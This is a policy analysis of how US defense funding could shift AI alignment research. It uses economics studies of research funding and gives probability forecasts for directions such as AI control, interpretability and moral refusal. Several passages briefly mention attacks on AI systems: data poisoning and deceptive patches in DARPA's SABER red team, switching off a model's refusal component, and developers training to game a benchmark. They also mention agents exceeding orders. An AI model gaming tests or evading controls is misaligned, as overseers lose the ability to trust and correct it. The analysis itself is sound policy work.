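### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics. It also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

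The study covers about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one invitation. Software scored how closely the invitation matched the scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. Myers could then compare how much a closer match and a larger budget each raised the chance of applying, after adjusting for the competition each scientist could expect.

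The main result is that moving a scientist one standard deviation away from their past work takes about four times as much expected funding. An abstract of the working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year and describes the change of direction as "qualitatively small".

Myers illustrates how small this is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Three possible next projects, all still in virology and spaced one standard deviation apart, are a trial of a dengue vaccine on monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

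Money mostly attracts people who were already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to the topic had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Some of the extra money may compensate scientists for working on an unappealing topic rather than for changing topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often used invitations to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those areas for good reasons. DARPA gives a similar reason for AI Forge. But Myers also found that targeted grants seemed to draw more productive scientists, and that benefit may outweigh the extra cost.

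### What a defense program could move

Myers's estimate allows a rough calculation for alignment research. Assume that the field has 3,000 researchers and that an ordinary grant, g, is about $333,000 a year, the amount at which a fourfold increase adds $1 million. Assume also that the defense program has to pay the whole of the larger grant. With a yearly budget of B, the number of lead researchers it can move by one standard deviation is

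n = B / 4g

Each lead researcher may also bring a team. The last two columns assume four other people per team, all of whom would otherwise have stayed on the old topic.

| Yearly budget | Lead researchers moved | People moved, with teams | Share of the field, with teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11 | 56 | 2% |
| $200 million | 150 | 750 | 25% |

The smaller budget would pay for ten AI Forge projects at the first-cycle limit, and the larger budget is hypothetical. Without the teams, the shares fall to 0.4 percent and 5 percent. If alignment researchers would change topic for twice their usual funding instead of four times, every figure in the table except the budgets would double.

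An AI Forge project pays at most $1.5 million, slightly more than the $1.33 million that the formula requires for one lead researcher. So the program pays about enough to persuade each winner to make one small change in research topic. A larger change, such as from the theory of idealized agents to defending drones against attack, would cost more, but Myers's estimate does not show how much more.

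The calculation probably overstates the effect on established researchers. Many winners will already be working on problems close to DARPA's challenges, and the money will let them do more of that work without changing their direction.

But it leaves out newcomers, who have no earlier papers to abandon. If 600 people joined the field in a year and a defense program attracted a tenth of them, it would influence 60 careers, slightly more than the $15 million program does in the table. A fellowship program could therefore redirect a young field for less money than research grants, much as rising student numbers changed physics during the Cold War.

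### Open and narrow calls for proposals

A funder may get more of what it wants by asking for less specific work. The US Air Force has long given small companies research awards to solve narrowly defined problems, such as finding a durable, electrically conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

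*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of award using 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

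Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points. It raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards did not improve any of these outcomes. There was weak evidence that they made companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, which policymakers consider a sign of dependence.

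The open awards did better even though they were smaller (about $50,000 compared with $150,000) and shorter (three months instead of nine). This supports the view that the definition of the problem matters more than the time allowed, at least for applied work.

Open calls also attracted younger companies, which could have explained the difference. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 companies that had applied to the conventional program before trying the open one. Among them, an open award still raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional program, awards on less specific topics led to more patents than awards on very specific ones.

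Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid Defense Department employee for the research, so neither was a complete outsider. The size of the effects is also uncertain, though the advantage of open awards held up in many checks.

The program funds neither basic research nor classified projects, and a patent is weak evidence of whether a science has stayed broad. Even in the open competition, companies had to find an Air Force use for their technology. But the study gives DARPA a practical reason to let researchers choose their own problems. AI Forge's nine challenges are much broader than a request for a new paint, but narrower than AICRAFT's invitation to propose any testable idea.

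### What secrecy orders did to later invention

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It canceled most of the remaining orders on a single day in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to measure how secrecy affects inventors and the people who might have built on their work.

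Gross first compared how often companies patented in a given area of technology before and after the war. Allowing for prewar patenting, Gross estimated that a company with all its wartime applications in an area made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that area between 1946 and 1950 than a company with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 24.5 points between 1956 and 1960, long after most of the secrecy orders had ended. For a company with a quarter of its applications made secret, the same estimate implies a drop of about 7 points between 1946 and 1950.

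Companies with wartime government research contracts showed no significant drop, while those without contracts showed a drop of about 40 points in 1946–50. A contractor could still sell a secret invention to the government, but other companies had often lost their only way to profit from one. Small companies also reacted more strongly than large ones.

Some companies may have continued their research but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks the stronger effect on small companies suggests that research itself fell, because large companies are usually quicker to replace patents with trade secrets.

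To study how secrecy affected later inventors, Gross compared secret applications from early in the war, which could stay secret for years, with those from near its end, which were secret for months. Comparing secret applications with public ones would have been misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Among secret patents from companies without government research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the technology and the year.

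Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. After that, the gap faded. The secret ideas were not lost for good, but work that would have built on them in those years never appeared.

The secrecy orders also limited the spread of technical knowledge, as the government wanted. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents spread through other patents and books only after 1945. The case for secrecy in cryptography depended on the same trade-off. Cryptography was among the most affected fields, with secrecy orders covering 45 percent of its applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents.

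Patents are a poor measure of university research, and most academics don't depend on them for income. The difference between contractors and everyone else may still apply to alignment. If a government restricted results on one topic, researchers with defense contracts could continue, while others would have a reason to work on something else. Work on the topic might then continue with fewer independent researchers to check it.

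### Whether defense money displaces other money

Government research spending could replace what companies would have spent anyway. This is hard to test because governments may support industries that were already about to grow. To address this, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used predicted changes in defense research budgets, which should depend less on an industry's own prospects. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

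"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that defense money increases private research on average. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent. In an industry with $100 million of public research money and $400 million of private money, an extra $10 million from the government would be followed by an extra $20 million to $24 million from companies. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the additional research made companies more productive.

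This supports DARPA's hope that AI Forge will draw companies into neglected problems. A defense program could also influence more research than its own budget pays for, since private money may follow it toward the same topics. Moretti and colleagues measured how much companies spent, not which questions they studied, so their result cannot show whether a field became narrower as it grew.

A company might invest more because it expects a defense contract. Philanthropists have no such motive and may move to topics that DARPA neglects. Because there are so few researchers to hire, some of the extra spending could go to higher salaries.

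### How far the numbers apply to alignment

Alignment could be easier to redirect than physics or medicine, because it is much younger than they were when these funders changed them and its standards of success are less settled. Many alignment researchers also have only a few years of past work to give up. But some have strong views about which risks matter, or object to working for the armed forces, and would refuse a grant that Myers's formula predicts they would accept.

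Secrecy could also do more harm in a young field. Mechanistic interpretability is so new that a gap of three or four years, like the one Gross found, would cover most of its growth.

An alignment researcher can often use the same rented computers for a different problem, whereas a biologist may need a new instrument that costs more than $100,000. Switching topics should therefore cost alignment researchers less than it cost NIH's applicants. But experiments on large models can be so expensive that a modest grant with generous computing would attract people whom the money alone would not. Access to rented computing also ends with the grant, so researchers may find it harder to continue on a topic after the funder leaves than physicists who already had an accelerator.

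The largest difference is that some alignment research depends on companies. The Navy could give oceanographers a ship, and the Atomic Energy Commission could give physicists an accelerator, but DARPA needs a company's consent to give researchers access to a leading AI model. For research that requires such access, quadrupling grant spending might attract no additional researchers, while one agreement with a company could open the topic to hundreds of people.

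## Which alignment directions would be favored, classified or neglected

DARPA has spent very little on alignment research so far. How much defense and intelligence agencies end up funding, as a share of the field, will partly determine which directions gain or lose.

### Three levels of involvement

These agencies are now only some of the many funders, so a researcher who dislikes DARPA's terms can apply elsewhere. Ten AI Forge projects at the first-cycle limit would cost less than 1 percent of what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

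Defense agencies would be the majority funder if they supplied more than half of the money outside companies. If Manifund's funders kept giving at their 2026 rate, that would take over $1.85 billion a year, about 120 times the cost of those ten projects. It would take less than half as much if Coefficient Giving stopped funding the field.

In a centralized project, the government would take direct control of building the most advanced AI, and alignment research on the leading models would happen inside the project. In 2024, a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The paper asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether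 it would be wise.

There is about an 85 percent chance that defense will still be one funder among many at the end of 2030, a 10 percent chance that it will be the majority funder and a 5 percent chance of a centralized project. These odds are judgments, because no record of similar cases would allow a calculation. A catastrophe or a war could overturn them within months. If Congress gave alignment research its own defense budget of more than $1 billion a year, that would suggest the odds were wrong.

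### Four questions

A defense agency has reason to ask whether a research direction serves a mission, whether researchers can show progress within a year or two, whether publication would help an adversary, and whether someone else would pay for the work.

Alignment directions that are useful and produce quick results attract defense money, while the danger of publishing their results mostly affects whether the work is kept secret. An agency may see no need to support work that companies already pay for, but a direction with other funders can survive without the agency.

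| Direction | Serves a mission? | Progress in two years? | Would publication help an adversary? | Would someone else pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Donors, companies |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes, for systems in use | Companies, for their own products |
| Evaluation of reliability | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Companies, governments |
| Evaluation of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies, governments |
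| General interpretability | Indirectly | Partly | Rarely | Companies, donors |
| Weaknesses of deployed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Scalable oversight | Partly | Experiments, but not theory | Rarely | Companies, Britain |
| Learning an operator's preferences | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Companies |
| Deciding whose values count | No | Rarely | No | A few donors |
| Formal proofs of safety | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Britain, some donors |
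| Agent foundations | No | Rarely | No | A few donors |
| Moral refusal | Conflicts with current policy | Yes | Sometimes | Some companies |
| Verifying agreements between states | Depends on policy | Prototypes only | Sometimes | A few donors |
| AI welfare | No | Rarely | No | A few donors |

A direction is favored if it gets a larger share of defense money than of other outside funders' money. This comparison excludes companies because they do not publish their safety budgets. The forecasts for each direction run to the end of 2030 and assume that defense is still one funder among many, unless another level of involvement is specified.

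### What national security professionals want

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government.

The respondents had the most confidence in technical work. When asked what would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, 74 or 79 percent rated testing and evaluation as effective, and 69 or 74 percent rated technical safeguards as effective (the publication gives different figures in different places). International coordination came last, at 44 percent.

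They were also more cautious than Hegseth's strategy. Given a choice between speed and safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Only 10 percent would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

The survey's most publicized result is weaker than it sounds. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61 percent of only 56 people who gave usable answers to both relevant questions, or about 34 people.

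The respondents were not asked which research the government should fund, and they do not set DARPA's budget. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, supported the survey, and its support may have influenced who agreed to take part. Still, the answers suggest that defense funding would be easy to win for testing and safeguards and harder to win for work on treaties.

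### What is already secret

DARPA already has a classified program on attacking AI systems. In SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a red team attacks AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles in exercises lasting at least a week. The team may corrupt training data, put deceptive patches in a camera's view, or use hacking and electronic warfare to reach the AI. DARPA says researchers have usually tested such attacks in controlled conditions, so the risks on a battlefield are largely unknown.

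DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that SABER is not fundamental research and that DARPA must approve any publication. Lead researchers must be US citizens with security clearance, although teams can do much unclassified work between exercises. DARPA wants the red team to find weaknesses and share feedback, but it "is not interested in defense" as part of this program. It also welcomes ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, which gives it another reason for secrecy, since an enemy who reads about a weakness can fix it.

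GARD, DARPA's earlier program on deceptive inputs, publicly released its tools and photographs of deceptive patches. SABER's researchers work on some of the same attacks, but against specific military systems instead of models in general. DARPA excluded language models from SABER, so the program is a better guide to how the Pentagon treats weaknesses in drones than in chatbots.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well general-purpose AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not create a licensing requirement.

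Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported on August 5 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. By then, officials had finished the rules for voluntary access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Trump had classified the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not these rules. The White House still withheld the rules, and an official said it did not have to "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

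People briefed on the rules told Axios that they cover only closed models, which the government would keep in high-security storage with a log of everyone who used them (*Scoop*, 2026). More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the rules to be published, arguing that secrecy favored the large companies that had seen them (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House had still not published them on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

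Companies already keep secrets without military involvement, so full openness is the wrong baseline for judging the effect of defense funding. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered risks from AI agents inside four companies. METR said that no redactions in that report were important to its conclusions except those it had pointed out.

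In November, METR was able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and describe much of what was missing. A researcher who sees classified evidence may not be able to do any of this.

### AI control and adversarial robustness

There is about an 80 percent chance that defense funding would favor AI control. Control is useful in almost any mission because commanders do not want an AI agent to exceed its orders, whatever the reason. Researchers can also measure progress quickly, for example by counting how many harmful actions a safeguard stops in a test.

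The best reason to doubt that defense funding will favor control research is that safeguards take time, and Hegseth's strategy treats delay as the greater danger. The Pentagon might praise control research and then waive the resulting safeguards. Award lists through 2030 would show that the forecast was wrong if control received a smaller share of defense grants than of philanthropic and civilian grants.

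General ideas about control, such as having one model check another, should stay public, but the exact safeguards on a military system will probably be kept secret because an attacker could plan around them.

Adversarial robustness is the direction most likely to be favored, with a probability of about 90 percent. The armed forces expect enemies to attack their systems, and a defense against a known attack is easy to score. Few companies need to protect a vehicle from an enemy who has painted patterns on a road, so the Pentagon may not be able to meet its needs by buying the protections companies already use to defend their chatbots from malicious users. If DARPA dropped the robustness theme from AI Forge, that would be strong evidence against this forecast.

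Some of this research will be secret. There is about an 85 percent chance that DARPA will not publish the collection of attack tools that SABER's teams are building. DARPA might release a version after the military has repaired its own vehicles, which would prove this forecast wrong and help civilians. Until then, a company whose delivery robots use similar vision software could keep selling robots with a weakness that cleared researchers know about. FEAL's designers were in much the same position when they proposed their cipher without knowing about differential cryptanalysis.

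### Evaluation

A defense funder would treat evaluations of whether a system will reliably do its job differently from evaluations of whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

Research on reliability will probably be favored and mostly open, with about a 75 percent chance of both. The survey respondents put testing first, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report broad agreement that the government lacks independent capacity to do it. But companies and civilian institutes already pay for a lot of testing, so DARPA may prefer to fund other work. The forecast would also be wrong if most defense-funded evaluation papers needed approval before publication, even if the research were well funded.

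Tests of dangerous abilities are already becoming secret. The government's hacking benchmark and its threshold have about an 85 percent chance of staying classified through 2030. This secrecy makes sense because a developer could train a model to perform well or badly on a published test, and criminals could use detailed results to choose a model.

But outsiders also need to know whether the test is any good. In its speech contests, DARPA hid the test recordings but published the formula for the score. With the hacking benchmark, the government has classified the threshold and the process as well. Suppose a model fails 30 of 40 tasks and the NSA decides it falls below the threshold. A researcher who knew the tasks might notice that the 10 it passed were enough to break into a hospital.

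Companies may keep this kind of research fairly open despite the government, because they can publish their own test results and customers may ask for them. Pressure from other countries could also help keep it open. The forecast would be wrong if the benchmark's method and threshold were published, even without the tasks.

Control over access may matter more than money. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing center to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Either step could reduce the number of people able to check a new model independently,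 and neither required a research grant.

### Interpretability

General interpretability already has well-funded backers and serves military missions only indirectly, so defense money may not change its share of alignment research much. The chance that defense funders will favor it is perhaps 55 percent.

There is demand for interpretability. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's questions on nuclear weapons, 52 percent put limited transparency or interpretability among the three greatest risks of using AI in nuclear systems. If DARPA shared that concern, it could fund enough work on causal explanations to make the 55 percent estimate look much too low. The estimate would look too high if AI Forge dropped interpretability from its list of themes.

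Most defense-funded interpretability research at universities will probably stay free of publication review (about 75 percent), because Directive 189 protects it and explanations of how networks learn are hard to use as weapons. But there is about an 80 percent chance that no defense-funded researcher will openly publish a weakness that the military has not yet fixed in a model it is using.

Both forecasts assume that officials can separate a general method from a weakness, which is often difficult. Suppose researchers find the part of a network that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Their method for finding it is general, but the location of that part in a military model is a weakness, because an intruder who could alter the model might switch that part off. Researchers have to demonstrate a method on some model, so one paper may contain both the method and a weakness.

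The easiest solution is to publish results only on openly released models that the military does not use. Scientists could still discuss methods, but they would know less about whether the methods worked on the most capable systems. If DARPA began to review all interpretability papers because it could not tell which ones were sensitive, the forecast that this research would stay open would be wrong.

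### Scalable oversight

Intelligence analysts may soon need to check AI work they could not have done themselves. The survey respondents were enthusiastic about using AI to sort through huge amounts of intelligence, but many also wanted a person to verify the results. DARPA's challenge on scientific expertise deals with the same problem.

There is about a 60 percent chance that scalable oversight would get a smaller share of defense funding than of other outside funding. Companies need it to train their models, and Britain funds research on the theory of debate, so an agency looking for neglected problems has better choices. An experiment on whether debate helps people judge answers can be done in a year, but proving that an honest debater can always win may take longer.

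This forecast could be wrong because companies mostly need oversight for tasks their customers care about, such as programming. But an intelligence agency has to judge claims about secret facts, where an enemy may have planted some of the evidence and the right answer may not emerge for years. If IARPA or DARPA started a large program on that problem, defense could become one of the main funders of oversight research.

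### Value learning

There is about a 70 percent chance that defense funding would favor research on how AI systems learn what an operator wants. A planning system that understood a commander's priorities would need fewer instructions, and researchers could test it by comparing its choices with the commander's. The Pentagon might instead leave this research to companies, which are developing similar methods for their customers. If no new defense programs on learning preferences begin by 2030, that would count against the forecast.

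Research on whose values should count will almost certainly (about 90 percent) become a smaller share of alignment work. A commander may want a supply route kept secret, while the people who live along it want a warning. Better methods of learning preferences would describe both wishes more accurately, but someone would still have to decide between them. Law and the chain of command already settle much of that decision for the military.

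DARPA already pays for research on medics' judgments, and allied armies disagree about when force is acceptable. Both facts might lead the Pentagon to study conflicts between values more seriously. The forecast that defense agencies would neglect these conflicts would be wrong if they spent a larger share of their alignment money on them than philanthropists did. Even one solicitation asking researchers to weigh civilians' judgments against an operator's would be surprising.

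### Theory

Formal proofs of safety have about a 65 percent chance of being favored, since the military has wanted them for decades. If proofs about realistic AI systems still take too long to write, officials may again settle for proofs about a simplified design, or lose interest. AI Forge awards that include no formal methods would be evidence of this.

Agent foundations will probably lose share (about a 75 percent chance). A theorem about an idealized agent that reasons perfectly may be important, but a project manager could not easily demonstrate it to a military council after 12 months.

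The Pentagon's basic research budget is the main reason this forecast could be wrong. It has supported mathematics with no immediate application, and the 2016 paper on paperclips and staples received money from a DARPA program on scientific discovery. Agent foundations is such a small field that a single manager who cared about it could fund much of it. The forecast would be wrong if theorists received several defense grants of three years or more without promising an application.

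### Moral refusal

Research on moral refusal concerns how a model should recognize and decline a seriously wrong request, even if it is lawful. It conflicts with the "any lawful use" wording that Hegseth wants in contracts. There is about a 90 percent chance that no defense agency will fund it.

Companies that want defense contracts have a reason to avoid this direction, so defense involvement could also shrink it without hiring anyone away. An enemy could also use published research to learn what makes a military model refuse, then try to imitate those conditions, for instance by making an ammunition dump look like a clinic.

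Many people in national security would still support firm limits. In the survey, 56 percent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent wanted a ban on AI in mass surveillance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe three 2026 bills that would put restrictions like Anthropic's into federal law. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule that would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

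If Congress passed such laws, the Pentagon would need systems that obeyed them. Research on refusing clearly unlawful orders therefore has a better chance of getting defense money, perhaps 60 percent. But officials might decide that people should enforce the law and that models should simply follow instructions. If no defense agency had requested research on refusing unlawful orders by the end of 2030, this forecast would be wrong. A defense solicitation for research on refusing lawful orders would refute the first forecast.

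### Verifying agreements between states

Suppose two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each would want proof that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would want inspectors to copy its models. One possible solution is to build controls or recording devices into AI chips.

Research on verifying limits on AI training lacks an obvious funder, because companies gain little from it and a military that believes it is in a race may see such limits as a threat to its mission. There is about a 70 percent chance that this work will get less than 2 percent of defense spending on alignment research. Engineers could build a prototype verification system within two years, but they could not show that a rival state would accept it.

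Political support could change this quickly. In the survey, 61 percent favored arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent opposed them. Such agreements need verification, and defense agencies know a lot about how governments cheat. But a weapons treaty might not limit AI training, and respondents had little confidence in international coordination. A DARPA program on checking how other countries use AI chips would probably refute the forecast.

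Such a program would also have an unusual reason to publish. A country is unlikely to trust a device that its rival designed in secret, so both sides would need to inspect the design, even if doing so helped them look for ways around it.

### AI welfare

AI welfare research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. It is more a related field than a part of alignment research. It serves no obvious defense mission, has no agreed measure of success and could be awkward for an organization that expects to lose thousands of drones in battle. There is about a 95 percent chance that no defense agency will start a program on it.

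Welfare researchers could still benefit indirectly from defense money, because tools that show what is happening inside a model might help them test whether its reports about itself are accurate. A defense program with AI welfare among its stated goals would refute the forecast, but a paper that only used a DARPA-funded tool would not.

### The case that every direction would grow

Supporters of defense funding can accept all of these forecasts and still argue that nobody would lose. Particle physics flourished under military funding, and Moretti and colleagues found that defense money tends to attract private money. Philanthropists could also move their money to the questions DARPA neglects.

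The argument depends on people as well as money. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers, of whom 60 (2 percent) study the question of whose values should count. Defense agencies hire 300 researchers evenly from across the field, so this group loses 6 and has 54 left. If 600 newcomers then join the field and 2 percent of them choose the same question, the group gains 12 and ends up with 66.

The group has grown by a tenth, although its share of the larger field has fallen from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent. If only 1 percent of the newcomers join it, the group gains 6 people and returns to 60, and if fewer join, it ends up below 60. So the argument holds when defense money attracts enough new people and some of them can still build a career outside the military's priorities.

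There is about a 70 percent chance that at least 12 of the 14 directions in the table will have more researchers at the end of 2030 than in 2026. Funding for the field is rising quickly, and small directions need only a few recruits to grow. Moral refusal and agent foundations are the most likely exceptions. Even so, small directions could lose their senior researchers, and newcomers would then have nobody to learn from. Counting active authors in each direction would test the forecast, which would be wrong if three or more directions shrank.

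To judge whether defense money had helped the field, it would be more useful to know where newly funded researchers had come from and what they would otherwise have done than to know how much the field had grown. Growth alone would not show that the money had helped, because the field might have grown as much without it.

### If defense paid for most of the field

Defense funding could shrink a research direction's share of alignment funding without cutting its budget. If defense matched all other outside spending on alignment but put nothing into deciding whose values count, that work's share would fall by half.

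If defense becomes the majority funder, there is about a 65 percent chance that moral refusal, agent foundations and the question of whose values count will together lose at least half their share within five years. University departments would have good reason to hire people who could win defense grants, who would then train the next group of students.

University physics is the main counterexample, since physicists around 1950 could still study questions with no military use. The Pentagon could give alignment researchers the same freedom through long grants that let them choose their topics. If it did and the three directions kept most of their share, the forecast would be wrong.

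### Inside a centralized project

Under a centralized government project, philanthropists could still fund outside researchers but could not give them access to the government's models. This would hurt theoretical work least, and interpretability and evaluation most.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several protections against a narrow agenda. Each alignment agenda the project pursued would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object through a surrogate, who would keep them anonymous and seek a resolution.

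If a centralized AGI project begins, there is about a 65 percent chance that it will include a dedicated program on verifying international agreements. Its leaders might discover that they could not build AGI safely, and would then need a way to stop without letting a rival continue. Leaders who cared only about winning, however, might see no use for verification. Without a centralized project, verification will probably be neglected. The forecast would be wrong if the project's budget had no money for verification after two years.

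There is about a 90 percent chance that the project would classify most interpretability and evaluation results on its most advanced models. It could have good reasons to share some of them, since a finding about deceptive models might prevent an accident in another country. The forecast would be wrong if the project regularly published detailed results on its newest models.

Separate teams would preserve a variety of research directions only as long as the project's leaders kept funding them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let teams merge if one direction looked especially promising, which makes sense when the evidence is good. But under pressure to finish first, leaders might merge teams too early, and outside researchers would not have access to the models they would need to show that the merger was a mistake.
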